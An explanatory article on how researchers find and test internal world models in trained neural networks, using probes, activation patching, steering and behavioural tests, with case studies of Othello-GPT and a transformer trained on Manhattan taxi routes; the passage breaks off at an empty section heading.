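# Finding and interpreting internal world models and simulations in trained neural networks

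## What an internal world model is and how researchers look for one

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of sums and products. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and they are set by training. Programmers supply examples, or a reward for good actions, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Although programmers do not write the rules of chess or the streets of a city into the weights, some networks develop an internal world model, a representation that corresponds in structure to the system that produced their data.

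Good performance alone does not show that a network has formed a world model. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell describes a skin lesion classifier that had learned to use rulers as a shortcut, because the malignant lesions in its training photographs more often had a ruler beside them. Researchers disagree about whether large language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, rely on many such shortcuts or on something more like a world model. The disagreement is partly about what "world model" means. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, found no accepted definition. Researchers apply the term to video generators that do not model actions, to language models and to medical simulators.

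### A corridor of five cells

A robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a wall at each end and a charger in cell 4. It starts in cell 3 and takes four random steps left or right, staying where it is if it steps into a wall. A small neural network then has to choose the next move, given only the list of those four steps. The correct answer is "right" from cells 1 to 3, "left" from cell 5 and "wait" at the charger. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has observed, so here the network is the robot's policy.

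This network could contain a *state model*, which encodes the current state, such as the robot being in cell 2. It could also contain a *transition model*, which encodes what follows from a state and an action. For example, moving right from cell 2 leads to cell 3, but moving right from cell 5 leaves the robot there because of the wall. The network could also run a *simulation*, or rollout, which applies the transition model repeatedly to steps that have not happened. Starting from cell 1, simulating three steps right gives cell 2, cell 3 and then cell 4, which has the charger, while simulating three steps left gives cell 1 every time. Finally, it could form a *plan*, which is a representation of future actions, such as "right, right, right", that influences the present action.

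The network could also work without any of these. If each of four steps is one of two kinds, there are only sixteen possible lists, and a stored table of sixteen answers would produce perfect moves. So four questions remain open no matter how well the robot drives. Answering them requires examining the network's activations, the numbers it computes at a given layer for a given input.

| Question | Evidence from the corridor that would answer it | What could be mistaken for it |
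|---|---|---|
| Does the network encode the present state? | A simple readout of the activations gives the robot's cell | The readout works out the cell from the list of steps |
| Does it encode the effects of actions? | The activations hold "right leads to 3" as well as "now in 2", and changing the encoded cell changes the encoded effect | The readout finds the present cell and adds one |
| Does it work through several steps or alternatives before the output? | Cells 2, 3 and 4 appear in turn, and altering an early one shifts the later ones | A stored answer for each cell |
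| Does the output depend on any of this? | Changing the encoded cell from 2 to 5 turns "right" into "left" | The change also carries over other information |

Showing that a network encodes the effects of actions is harder than it looks. Suppose the network has five numbers, one per cell, and sets the number for the robot's cell to 1 and the rest to 0. Shifting each number one place along, except the last, which stays put, gives the cell the robot would reach by stepping right. That shift is a linear operation, so even a very simple readout can return the next cell from a network that encodes only the current one.

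### A definition with three safeguards

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the state model an exact meaning. Let W be the world, whatever it was that produced the data, and let α be the observation function that turns the world into inputs X. The network is a function f from X to outputs Y. Cut it at a middle layer and it becomes two functions in succession, f = f₂ ∘ f₁, where f₁ leads from X to the inner space Z and f₂ leads from Z to Y. Then Z contains a world model M if there are two simple functions, φ₁ from W to M and g from Z to M, such that

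φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

Both sides start from the world and arrive at the same simplified description of it. On the left side, someone looks at the corridor and writes down the cell. The right side goes from the world to the list of steps, then through the first half of the network, and then through the readout g. Both φ₁ and g must come from classes of functions that the researcher has fixed beforehand as simple; g is usually linear. Without that restriction, any g would satisfy the equation, because one could define φ₁ as whatever g produced.

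Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude cases that satisfy the equation trivially. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function reads M straight from the input X. In a corridor without walls, the cell would be 3 plus the steps right minus the steps left, so a linear readout of Z would find only what a linear readout of the input could also find. With walls, "left, left, left, right" ends in cell 2, "right, left, left, left" ends in cell 1, and no weighted sum of the four steps gives the correct cell for all sixteen lists. Real data often contain more of M than one might expect. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of parts of geography and social life. And by Floris Takens's theorem, a long enough series of single measurements is usually enough to reconstruct the full state of a dynamical system.

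The model is *emergent* only if no equally simple function reads M from the output Y. Had the trainers asked the network for the number of the robot's cell, finding that number one layer earlier would be no discovery. The answer "right", by contrast, fits three different cells. (Other writers use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly in training, which is not the sense here.)

A world model can meet both conditions and still have no effect on the network's output. Li and colleagues describe an internal space Z = Z₁ ⊕ Z₂, where Z₁ contains the world model and f₂ takes its input only from Z₂. To rule this out, they require a *causal* world model. In the strict version, M determines the whole output, meaning there is a function φ₂ from M to Y with φ₂ ∘ g = f₂. In the weaker version, M determines some aspect of the output that varies. Their example is a network trained to predict the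 next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment. Fixing the neuron at zero made the generated text negative and fixing it at one made it positive, so the neuron controlled the text's tone, though it didn't determine the next character.

Few networks satisfy such equations exactly, and Li and colleagues accept good approximations. A loose fit suggests that a world model explains part of the behaviour and a collection of heuristics explains the rest. They leave the effects of actions, and therefore all simulation, to later work. Their definition covers whether a network encodes the state and whether the output depends on it, but not the two questions in between.

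### Models that run forward

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from reward, "world model" means only the part that this definition omits, an approximation of P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) traces the usage to David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2018 proposed that an agent learn a simulator of its environment and plan with it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, writes the transition rule as T(z′ | z, a) and shows how an agent that cannot see the state would use it. The agent keeps a probability for each state, updates these probabilities with T when it acts, and corrects them at the next observation. For example, a robot that assigns equal probability to cells 2 and 3 and then steps right should assign equal probability to cells 3 and 4.

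Engineers who build a component for predicting the environment into an agent know where that component is. A model-free agent is trained by reward without one, so any transition model it has must have formed during training, and researchers do not know in advance where to look for it. Conversely, a network that predicts the next state perfectly by looking it up in a table is a world model in the engineering sense, but it need not contain one as Li and colleagues define it.

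A model can predict single steps well without being able to simulate many in a row. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes local prediction, which doesn't guarantee that the steps will fit together coherently, from simulation good enough to base decisions on. If a transition model gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, it gets a run of ten steps entirely right only about 60% of the time. The paper also distinguishes simulation from its use in planning. A weather emulator, for example, can run many steps ahead without a planner.

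In the lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) prefers a scale to a yes-or-no definition and ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. His examples are models of the solar system. A map shows the sizes and distances of the planets, but not where they will be in three weeks. An orrery, a clockwork model with a crank, shows future positions and eclipses, but its gears have the present orbits built in, so it can't show what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places. That requires a simulator that computes the forces. In the corridor example, a map shows the robot's cell and the charger, an orrery predicts where three steps right will lead, and a simulator can also account for somebody adding a wall between cells 3 and 4. Andreas placed the language models of 2024 somewhere between maps and orreries when they generate text in the ordinary way.

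People consult maps and orreries, and Mitchell asks what uses a model that is inside a brain or a neural network. In a network, only the rest of the computation could use it, so the fourth question needs its own evidence.

### Reading what is stored

A single neuron usually doesn't stand for just one thing. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features share neurons and interfere with one another. For example, a network can represent five cells in two dimensions as five arrows in a plane, 72 degrees apart. The activation then measures 1 along cell 1's arrow when the robot is in cell 1, and about 0.31 when it is in either cell with a neighboring arrow. The correct cell's arrow still gives the largest reading. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the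 insides of networks, warn that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, since neurons can respond to several unrelated things for other reasons. Whatever the cause, it makes sense to look for directions in the space of activations as well as single neurons.

Researchers use probes to find such directions. They freeze the network, record its activations on many inputs, label each input with the fact of interest (here, the robot's cell) and train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. A linear probe only computes weighted sums, so if it succeeds on new inputs, the activations encode the fact in a form that takes little further computation to extract. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can find facts encoded in more complex ways, but it can also compute the fact itself. Andreas says he keeps probes simple because a deep one might learn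 to parse the text itself, and its success would then be evidence about the probe rather than the network. A probe's failure is also weak evidence, because the network may store the fact in a form that the probe cannot read.

A probe's accuracy can partly reflect what the probe itself has learned rather than what the network stores. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language network. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, for which they randomly assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags, which it kept throughout. The network has no reason to store these random tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while a nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt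 and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the nonlinear one, although the two were almost equally accurate on the real task. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second, but the second gave better selectivity.

Control tasks assume that the representation can't help a probe learn random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after finding that its own type of probe reached 74.48% on random tags, despite appearing highly selective in other checks. The choice of control also depends on which shortcut the probe might be using. Our robot starts in cell 3, so a probe applied after every step could beat chance just by detecting how many steps have passed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language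 models by giving all activations at one position in a chain of reasoning the same random label, so that a control probe can learn only position. A second control shuffles the true labels within each position. All 50 of the main probes beat this second control, so they were using information other than position.

The logit lens needs no training. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer reads from and adds to one running vector, the residual stream. The network computes its output from the final state of that vector, so a researcher can apply the output layer to the vector at a middle layer and see what output the network would give at that point. In the corridor example, this might show "right" already scoring higher than "left" halfway through the network. It could never show "cell 2", because the output has no entry for cells. An early answer in the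 stream also doesn't prove that later layers use it.

### Testing whether it is used

Probes and the logit lens establish associations. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish associations from the effects of interventions, which are deliberate changes to the activations, and from claims about what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence of an association is not enough to support either of the other two kinds of claim. For example, an earlier layer might encode some other fact that affects both the activation under study and the output, and a probe would then succeed even if the activation itself had no effect on the output.

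Two versions of the corridor network, A and B, make the same moves, and a linear probe finds the robot's cell in the middle layer of both with perfect accuracy. In A, the second half of the network turns the cell into a move. In B, the middle layer also holds an answer looked up in a memorised table of the sixteen lists, and the second half takes its input only from that answer.

Activation patching distinguishes the two networks. A researcher runs each network on "left, left, left, right", which ends in cell 2 and calls for "right", and then on "left, right, right, right", which ends in cell 5 and calls for "left". The researcher then repeats the first run, but replaces the part of the activation that encodes the cell with the corresponding part from the second run. Network A switches to "left", but Network B still answers "right" because its second half never receives the encoded cell.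 The patch has to be narrow because replacing the whole middle layer would also carry over the looked-up answer and make both networks switch. Barez and colleagues describe this narrow form, in which researchers exchange only the component that lies in the probe's directions. A switch shows that the output uses information in this component, but does not rule out other routes to the same answer.

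Steering is an intervention that doesn't need a second run. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction, such as the direction for cell 5, to the activations and checks whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Joshi and colleagues point to cases where a probe was highly accurate but steering along the same direction did not reliably change behaviour. The network may not use the direction at all, or it may write the same information into the residual stream at several layers, so that changing one layer is not enough. Successful steering is also limited evidence, because a large addition can produce activations that no real input would cause, and because superposition means that changing one feature also disturbs others.

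Ablation removes something and looks for damage. It can set a component to zero or to its average, or delete a single direction. For a probe direction w and an activation h, the version known as amnesic probing computes

h̃ = h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²) w,

which leaves everything in h except its component along w. If the robot then drives badly, the deleted information probably mattered, provided the deletion did not harm neighbouring features. If it drives as well as before, the question stays open: a network with two copies of the robot's cell can lose one and still drive perfectly.

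### Weights and behaviour

Researchers can also read the weights and work out what function they compute. For the corridor, this would mean finding the connections that turn "cell 2" and "right" into "cell 3", and those that keep the position unchanged when a move runs into the wall. This gives the most direct evidence of a transition model, because it shows the mechanism and how it would act on inputs that nobody has tried. The work is slow, and superposition makes it slower. Complete accounts exist mainly for small networks trained on well-defined tasks such as modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, like hours on a clock). For large networks, researchers usually trace only a few components.

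Behavioural tests, by contrast, examine only a network's outputs. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, based theirs on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules. Two histories lead to effectively the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. "Left, left, left, left" and "right, left, left, left" both end in cell 1, so a network with a correct model should treat every continuation of them alike. If two histories end in different cells, it should treat at least one continuation differently. A network that fails has no accurate model guiding its outputs, whatever a probe may find inside. Passing is weaker evidence about the inside, since the table of sixteen answers also gets all of its sixteen lists right. But the table has no entry for a list of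 five steps, and a behavioural test becomes more informative as the number of possible histories grows beyond what the network could have memorised.

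## Othello-GPT: a game board inside a model trained on move lists

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that continues lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its training data contained no boards or rules, but its activations encode what is on every square. The rules determine the true board after each move, so researchers can compare it exactly with the board they read from the network. Several groups have done so since 2022.

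In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a row, column or diagonal line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Because a move can change squares far from the new disc, a list such as "E3, D3, C4" doesn't directly show who owns which square.

### Training on move lists

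In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network only on lists of Othello moves. The network learned to predict the next word in a list, using a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each square where a player can put a disc (the four central squares are full from the start). Nothing in the input indicates that C4 and C5 are neighbours. One version was trained on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games.

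The test was whether the network's most likely next move was legal, in games that it had not seen. The synthetic version chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the championship version 5.17%. An untrained network with random weights did so 93.29% of the time. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, and trained the network again. It still made only 0.02% errors, so it can't have been repeating stored lists. (It may have met some of the same boards by other routes, since different orders of moves can lead to the same position.)

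### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate of at least 20.4% in every layer, compared with roughly 27% on the untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer reduced the error rate to 1.7% on the trained network, but it was still about 26% on the untrained one. That difference makes it unlikely that the nonlinear probes were computing the board from a record of the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

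Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, again used linear probes on the same network, but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6% in the best layer, slightly above the 98.7% that nonlinear probes reached with the old labels.

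The difference arises because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for an opposing disc, and let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc's colour is then m × t, where +1 is black and −1 is white. A linear probe can read m and t but can't multiply them. The direction that means "black" on Black's turns means "white" on White's turns, so a linear probe trained on all moves finds no direction that works for both. A nonlinear probe can multiply m and t, and the earlier nonlinear probes had probably learned to do this.

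The relative labels also suit the task better. The network predicts moves for both sides, and the rules for a legal move are the same for both once the colours are swapped. Some of its attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier moves to the current one, attend only to every second move, and so to one player's moves. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own networks and found the same contrast, with a best accuracy of 75.8% for the old labels and 99.5% for the relative ones.

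A probe's result therefore depends on the variables the researcher chooses, even when the network and the type of probe stay the same. If nobody had tried the second set of labels, Othello-GPT would still be the standard example of a nonlinear world model. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto networks, and give the example of a hypothetical neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but Newton's law of gravity contains the squared distance, so the square may be the more natural quantity for a network that computes gravity.

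Even "mine" and "yours" leave some choices open. A separate probe for each square treats "C4 is mine" and "C5 is mine" as unrelated facts. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, treat squares and colours as distinct concepts. Their probe scores label c on square s as

score(s, c) = r_sᵀ M(h) f_c,

where r_s is a vector for the square, f_c is a vector for the label, and the matrix M(h) is a linear function of the activation h. When Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, fitted both kinds, this probe reached 99.2% accuracy and the ordinary linear one 99.4%, although the first had only 58% as many parameters. The code for "mine" seems to have much in common from one square to the next.

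### Flipping one disc

To find out whether the network uses the board, researchers edit the encoded squares and look at the predicted moves. A short game is enough to follow one edit through. The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023), an essay by Kenneth Li, illustrates the rules with the opening E3, D3. After those two moves White has D3, D4 and D5, and Black has E3, E4 and E5 alongside them. It is Black's turn, so the white disc on D4 is "yours". To flip it, Nanda and colleagues' method adds the probe's "mine" direction for D4 to the residual stream,

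x′ = x + αp,

where x is the activation, p is the direction and α sets the size of the push. They repeat the addition at every layer. The list of moves in the input stays as it was.

| Disc on D4 | Legal moves for Black |
|---|---|
| White, as played | C2, C3, C4, C5, C6 |
| Black, after the edit | C2, C3, C5, C6, D2, D6 |

C4 is no longer legal because D4 was the only disc it enclosed. D2 becomes legal because D3 now lies between it and a black disc on D4, and D6 becomes legal because D5 lies between it and the same black disc. No real game leads to the edited board, because each side always has three discs after two moves, and here Black has four.

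The edited board has six legal moves, so the test takes the network's six most likely moves and counts wrong inclusions and omissions. If the edit had no effect, the top five would still be C2 to C6, and the sixth would normally be illegal. That would make four errors: C4 and the sixth move wrongly included, and D2 and D6 omitted. If the later layers used the edited board, the network would pick exactly the six moves in the second row and make no errors.

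Averaged over 1,000 positions per test, the results are very close to the second outcome. In the table below, "no edit" means the unedited network's predictions are scored against the altered board.

| Test | Errors with no edit | Errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, boards that real games can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, boards that no game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
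| Nanda and colleagues, adding a vector | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, second half of the game only | 1.99 | 0.11 |

Li and colleagues made their edits with the nonlinear probe, changing the activations step by step until the probe's output matched the new board. Adding a single vector worked just as well. In this test, each wrongly included move comes with a wrongly omitted one, so an average of 0.12 errors means that at most 6% of the edited positions had any error. Baldwin (2024) repeated the linear probes in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* and also reports near-perfect edits.

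The unreachable boards are the most informative case. A network could find legal moves on them by working from the encoded squares, but not by recalling replies it had associated with familiar positions.

Some networks encode the board without using it. Hazineh and colleagues trained a network with one layer and one attention head that chose legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read much of the board from single-layer networks, but editing the encoded board did not steer their predictions. These networks resemble Network B in the corridor, which stored the robot's cell but computed its answer from other information. A four-layer network did use its encoded board. In the eight-layer network, edits to a single layer worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, where the probe was close to its most accurate, presumably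 because the network has already used the board by then to compute its move.

The network may also rely less on its board representation late in the game. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the probe reads all 64 squares correctly with the first layer at which the logit lens gives the correct legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board. This still happened when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that made the moves legal. A simpler rule may be enough when few empty squares are left and most of them are legal moves. But their edits to the board representation still worked at this stage (see the last row of the table), so Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network runs more than one procedure and combines the results.

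### Local rules or a model of the game

These interventions show how later layers use the board, but not how earlier layers produce it. In 2024 Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager studied that step and concluded that Othello-GPT had most likely learned a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board.

One of their examples is a neuron in the second layer that becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the encoded state of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is usually right, because a move to A4 next to two occupied squares has often captured them. It is wrong if the move did not capture the discs, and later layers then have to correct the result. The rule also doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The analysis found 610 other neurons that each detect,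 almost without error, patterns that make one particular move legal. Still others respond mainly to how far the game has progressed. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh et al., 2025) automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron, and found that the neurons for the enclosing rule were concentrated in the later layers.

On this view, the network has enough partial rules to cover nearly every position in its data, but no compact procedure for Othello. Lin and her co-authors added that they could not rule out a compact procedure existing alongside the rules.

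Part of the reply is that Othello-GPT has too few layers to update the board move by move, as a person would. A game can last 60 moves, and Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about one layer per move to work this way. Othello-GPT has eight. It also can't use the finished board for move 20 to start on the board for move 21, because both should be complete by the same layer. It has to work on all the moves in parallel, with partial results, and using many rules that are usually right and correct one another may be close to the best method available.

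A list of local checks can also be an algorithm. An ordinary program for finding legal moves runs on a chip as a long series of small checks too. The list amounts to an algorithm if a short description generates it, such as "for every line of three squares, do the following". The neuron for A4 is evidence against this, since a short description would also have produced its counterparts elsewhere on the board. But it is only one neuron, and finding out would require a complete inventory of the rules.

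The objection also does little to weaken the case for a state model. The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doesn't require the earlier layers to compute the board tidily, so a board assembled from hundreds of rules of thumb still counts if later layers use it as one. The rules of thumb do cast doubt on its reliability, because partial rules that fit the training games may fail together in other games.

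The championship version seems to have this weakness. According to Cao and colleagues' summary of behavioural tests by Vafa and colleagues, it accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The synthetic version did not break down in this way. Cao and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that near-perfect board probes can coexist with memorised patterns. That is somewhat stronger than the early figures support, since the best nonlinear probe of Li and colleagues still had a 9.4% error rate on the championship version. Its board was already less accurate than the synthetic version's. Random play also covers far more of the game than expert play does, so partial rules learned from it have fewer gaps.

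### Seven more language models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, argue that probes can pick up spurious correlations and that a separate probe for each square doesn't measure how the whole board is arranged. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Llama 2 and Mistral. When the models were trained on the full set of synthetic games, fewer than 0.1% of each model's predictions were illegal.

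Yuan and Søgaard then compared the models with each other instead of probing for the board. They fitted a linear map W from one model's activations F₁ to another's F₂ by minimizing ‖WF₁ − F₂‖, then measured how similar the mapped activations were to F₂. Similarity ranged from about 69% to 97%, depending on the pair of models, the data and the fitting method. In examples from the best models, the square whose representation was closest to the predicted move's was next to it on the board. Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

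This conclusion is hard to accept because the comparison used models trained on only 20,000 games. With that many synthetic games, these models still chose illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. High similarity between models that haven't yet learned the rules can't be evidence that they represent the board accurately. All of them also received the same lists of moves, which could make their activations similar even if none of them encoded a board. The study includes no interventions, so it doesn't show whether the models use what they share. It does extend the results on legal play to larger models and other designs, but the evidence that a model encodes the board and that this affects its output still comes from the probes and edits.

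### Does it simulate moves ahead?

The first and fourth questions have clear answers for the synthetic version. The model encodes the current board, and its predictions depend on that board, most clearly in the middle layers.

It is less clear whether the network encodes the effects of actions. Nanda and colleagues found a linear code for the discs that the latest move had flipped. Their probe scored 97% on a measure that combines missed flips with false alarms. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of these discs changed the predicted moves to suit a board on which that disc had not flipped. This reduced the error from 1.69 to 0.49, but it worked less reliably than the direct edits. Cao and colleagues compared two legal moves from the same position, one that flips a certain disc and one that does not. In 1,000 pairs, the board probe's reading of that disc differed by about 14 on its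 raw scale, where a difference of 5 means odds of more than a hundred to one. The network therefore updates its board correctly for either move.

In both experiments, however, the move was already in the input. The experiments show that the network encoded the effect of a move that had been made, but not that it encodes what each available move *would* do. The network can identify legal moves without this. D2 is legal if a line of opposing discs running from it ends in one of the player's own, and the network can check this on the present board without working out the board that would follow. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Othello-GPT as having a hidden internal model of the rules as well as of the board. The evidence supports this for updating the board and recognising legal moves, but it does not show that the network has a transition model it can apply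 to moves nobody has made.

None of these experiments looked for an encoded future board. Yuan and Søgaard tested longer-term planning by asking their models for two moves in a row. For models trained on the full synthetic data with no earlier training on language, the error rate rose from under 0.1% for one move to between 2.8% and 5.5% for two. But as they define the task, the model's first move becomes part of the input for the second. A model could pass by using only the current board for each move, so success or failure is little evidence about simulation inside the network.

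The same applies when Othello-GPT writes out a whole game. Cao and colleagues had it generate 1,000 games by drawing each move at random from its own probabilities. About 11.5% of the games contained an illegal move, or roughly one illegal move in every 500. The 0.01% error rate from Li and colleagues is lower because it counts only the single most likely move. A generated game is a kind of rollout, but each move is output and then fed back as input, so it doesn't show that the network had worked out move 12 before it produced move 11.

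Looking ahead would not have improved the synthetic version's predictions. The moves in its training data were random, so the best prediction was an equal probability for every legal move, which depends only on the present board. Expert players do look ahead, so doing the same might have improved the championship version's predictions. When Li and colleagues flipped encoded discs one at a time in that version, its top-ranked move often depended on many squares that did not affect whether the move was legal. This is consistent with the network having learned something about strategy, but a network that had learned to recognize good positions without simulating any moves would produce the same pattern.

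## A model trained on Manhattan taxi routes

Tests of the network's behaviour and tests of its activations agree for the synthetic version of Othello-GPT, but they seem to contradict each other for a transformer trained on routes through Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues (2024) concluded from the transformer's outputs that it had not recovered the street map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same network's activations and found an almost complete map.

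### Routes as lists of turns

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as a line of text giving the origin, the destination and then one compass direction per move, such as N, NE or W. The text names no other intersections, so a network can track the taxi's position only by inferring it from the directions.

Three transformers were each trained on a different kind of route. The first learned from the shortest paths between the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides. The second learned from shortest paths calculated after adding random delays to the streets to imitate traffic. The third learned from 91 million random walks through the streets, with the end of each walk treated as its destination.

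All three models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time for pairs of origin and destination that were not in the training data. Their most likely next turn was legal more than 99% of the time.

A high rate of legal turns can be weak evidence of a world model, as Vafa and colleagues show with a variant of Connect Four. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because nearly all positions have no full columns. Legal turns are harder to guess in Manhattan, where an intersection typically has two exits among eight possible directions. But two intersections miles apart can have the same exits, so a network could confuse them and still choose a legal turn.

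### Testing the outputs

Vafa and colleagues therefore tried to draw the map that the outputs implied. They had each network write routes for 6,400 random pairs of intersections, and gave the routes to a program that started with the intersections in their real places and no streets. While a route was valid, the program added the real streets along it. When a route made an impossible turn, the program added a false street, choosing the one that allowed as many of the following turns as possible. The program also had limits, such as a maximum street length.

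The map drawn from the random-walk network's routes was tangled. Some streets labelled north-west ran east, and others could exist only as flyovers. About 20% of the routes were invalid, so Vafa and colleagues tested whether occasional errors could produce such a map. They mislabelled a turn in 20% of a set of valid routes and drew the map again, and the result was much closer to the real one.

In another test, the researchers imposed detours. At random points, they replaced the network's chosen turn with a different legal one, made sure the destination was still reachable, and let the network continue. In a harsher version, the replacement was always the legal turn the network ranked lowest.

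The compression test applies the Myhill–Nerode idea that two routes to the same state should allow the same continuations. It compares two different routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination. The network generates 30 continuations of the first route. The researchers then append each continuation to the second route and check the probability the network gives to every turn. If any turn's probability falls below 1%, the pair fails.

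| Training routes | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression score | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced at random | Valid routes, 75% replaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 10% | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 92% | 5% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% | 74% |

In the harsher detour test, the random-walk network's rate fell to 51% when Vafa and colleagues replaced three out of every four turns. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City", and that this made them fragile.

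The result became a popular example of a network that performs well without understanding. Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 that performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets, but the test replaced turns, and replacing 1% of them caused a collapse only in the two networks trained on shortest paths. The network trained on random walks was barely affected until detours became very frequent, because its training had covered far more of the possible turns. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa compares this to random Othello games, which include moves that champions would never make.

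### Finding the streets inside

Beckmann and colleagues focused on the 48-layer random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from rides passing through it and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave one direction per intersection. By comparing new activations with these averages, they identified the taxi's position correctly 99.7% of the time at layer 18. Vafa and colleagues' probe had already been nearly as accurate, so the more important question was whether the network used the position.

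To find out, Beckmann and colleagues "teleported" the taxi. They chose rides that had reached an intersection X, one move from the destination. Another intersection, T, was also one move from the destination, but in a different direction. At layer 11 they subtracted the direction for X and added the direction for T:

h′ = h + 1.5 u_T − 1.5 u_X.

If the destination is north of X and east of T, the edit should change the network's choice from north to east. In a sample of 200 such scenes, the network chose the move from T 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when the researchers used directions for random intersections. Across all 4,202 intersections they could test, 94% passed in more than half of their scenes. (The paper's headline figure of 99.3% counts intersections that passed at least once.)

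A network that tracks its position may still not represent where each street leads, so Beckmann and colleagues tested this separately. They used a short artificial prompt and replaced the activations for the origin, destination and current position with averages. They then added the activation direction for one intersection at the current position, gave the network a legal move, and measured which of the 4,516 intersection directions grew most afterwards. The direction for the correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested and in the top five for 93.3%.

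This is better evidence of a transition model than anything from Othello-GPT. The researchers chose the encoded state, and the network combined it with a move to produce the right next state. But the move was part of the input, so the experiment doesn't show that the network computes where each available turn would lead before choosing one.

Probes offer some evidence about those other turns. Beckmann and colleagues trained one linear probe per compass direction to predict the next intersection, then tested the probes at intersections left out of training. The probes were right 89.2% of the time, including for turns the taxi did not take. But as in the corridor example, a linear probe can sometimes compute the next state from the present one. Here, latitude and longitude are easy to read from the intersection directions, so the probe for "north" might owe some of its accuracy to shifting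 the position one block north.

Steering worked less well when Beckmann and colleagues repeated the test on two smaller networks trained on the same random walks. Although these networks drive better, the correct intersection reached the top five for only 39.7% of streets in one and 17.5% in the other. The researchers suspect that the artificial prompt suits them badly because it supplies only one past position. That is plausible, since the probes still recovered most streets in both networks, but the strongest evidence for encoded streets still comes from only one network.

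### A compass for the destination

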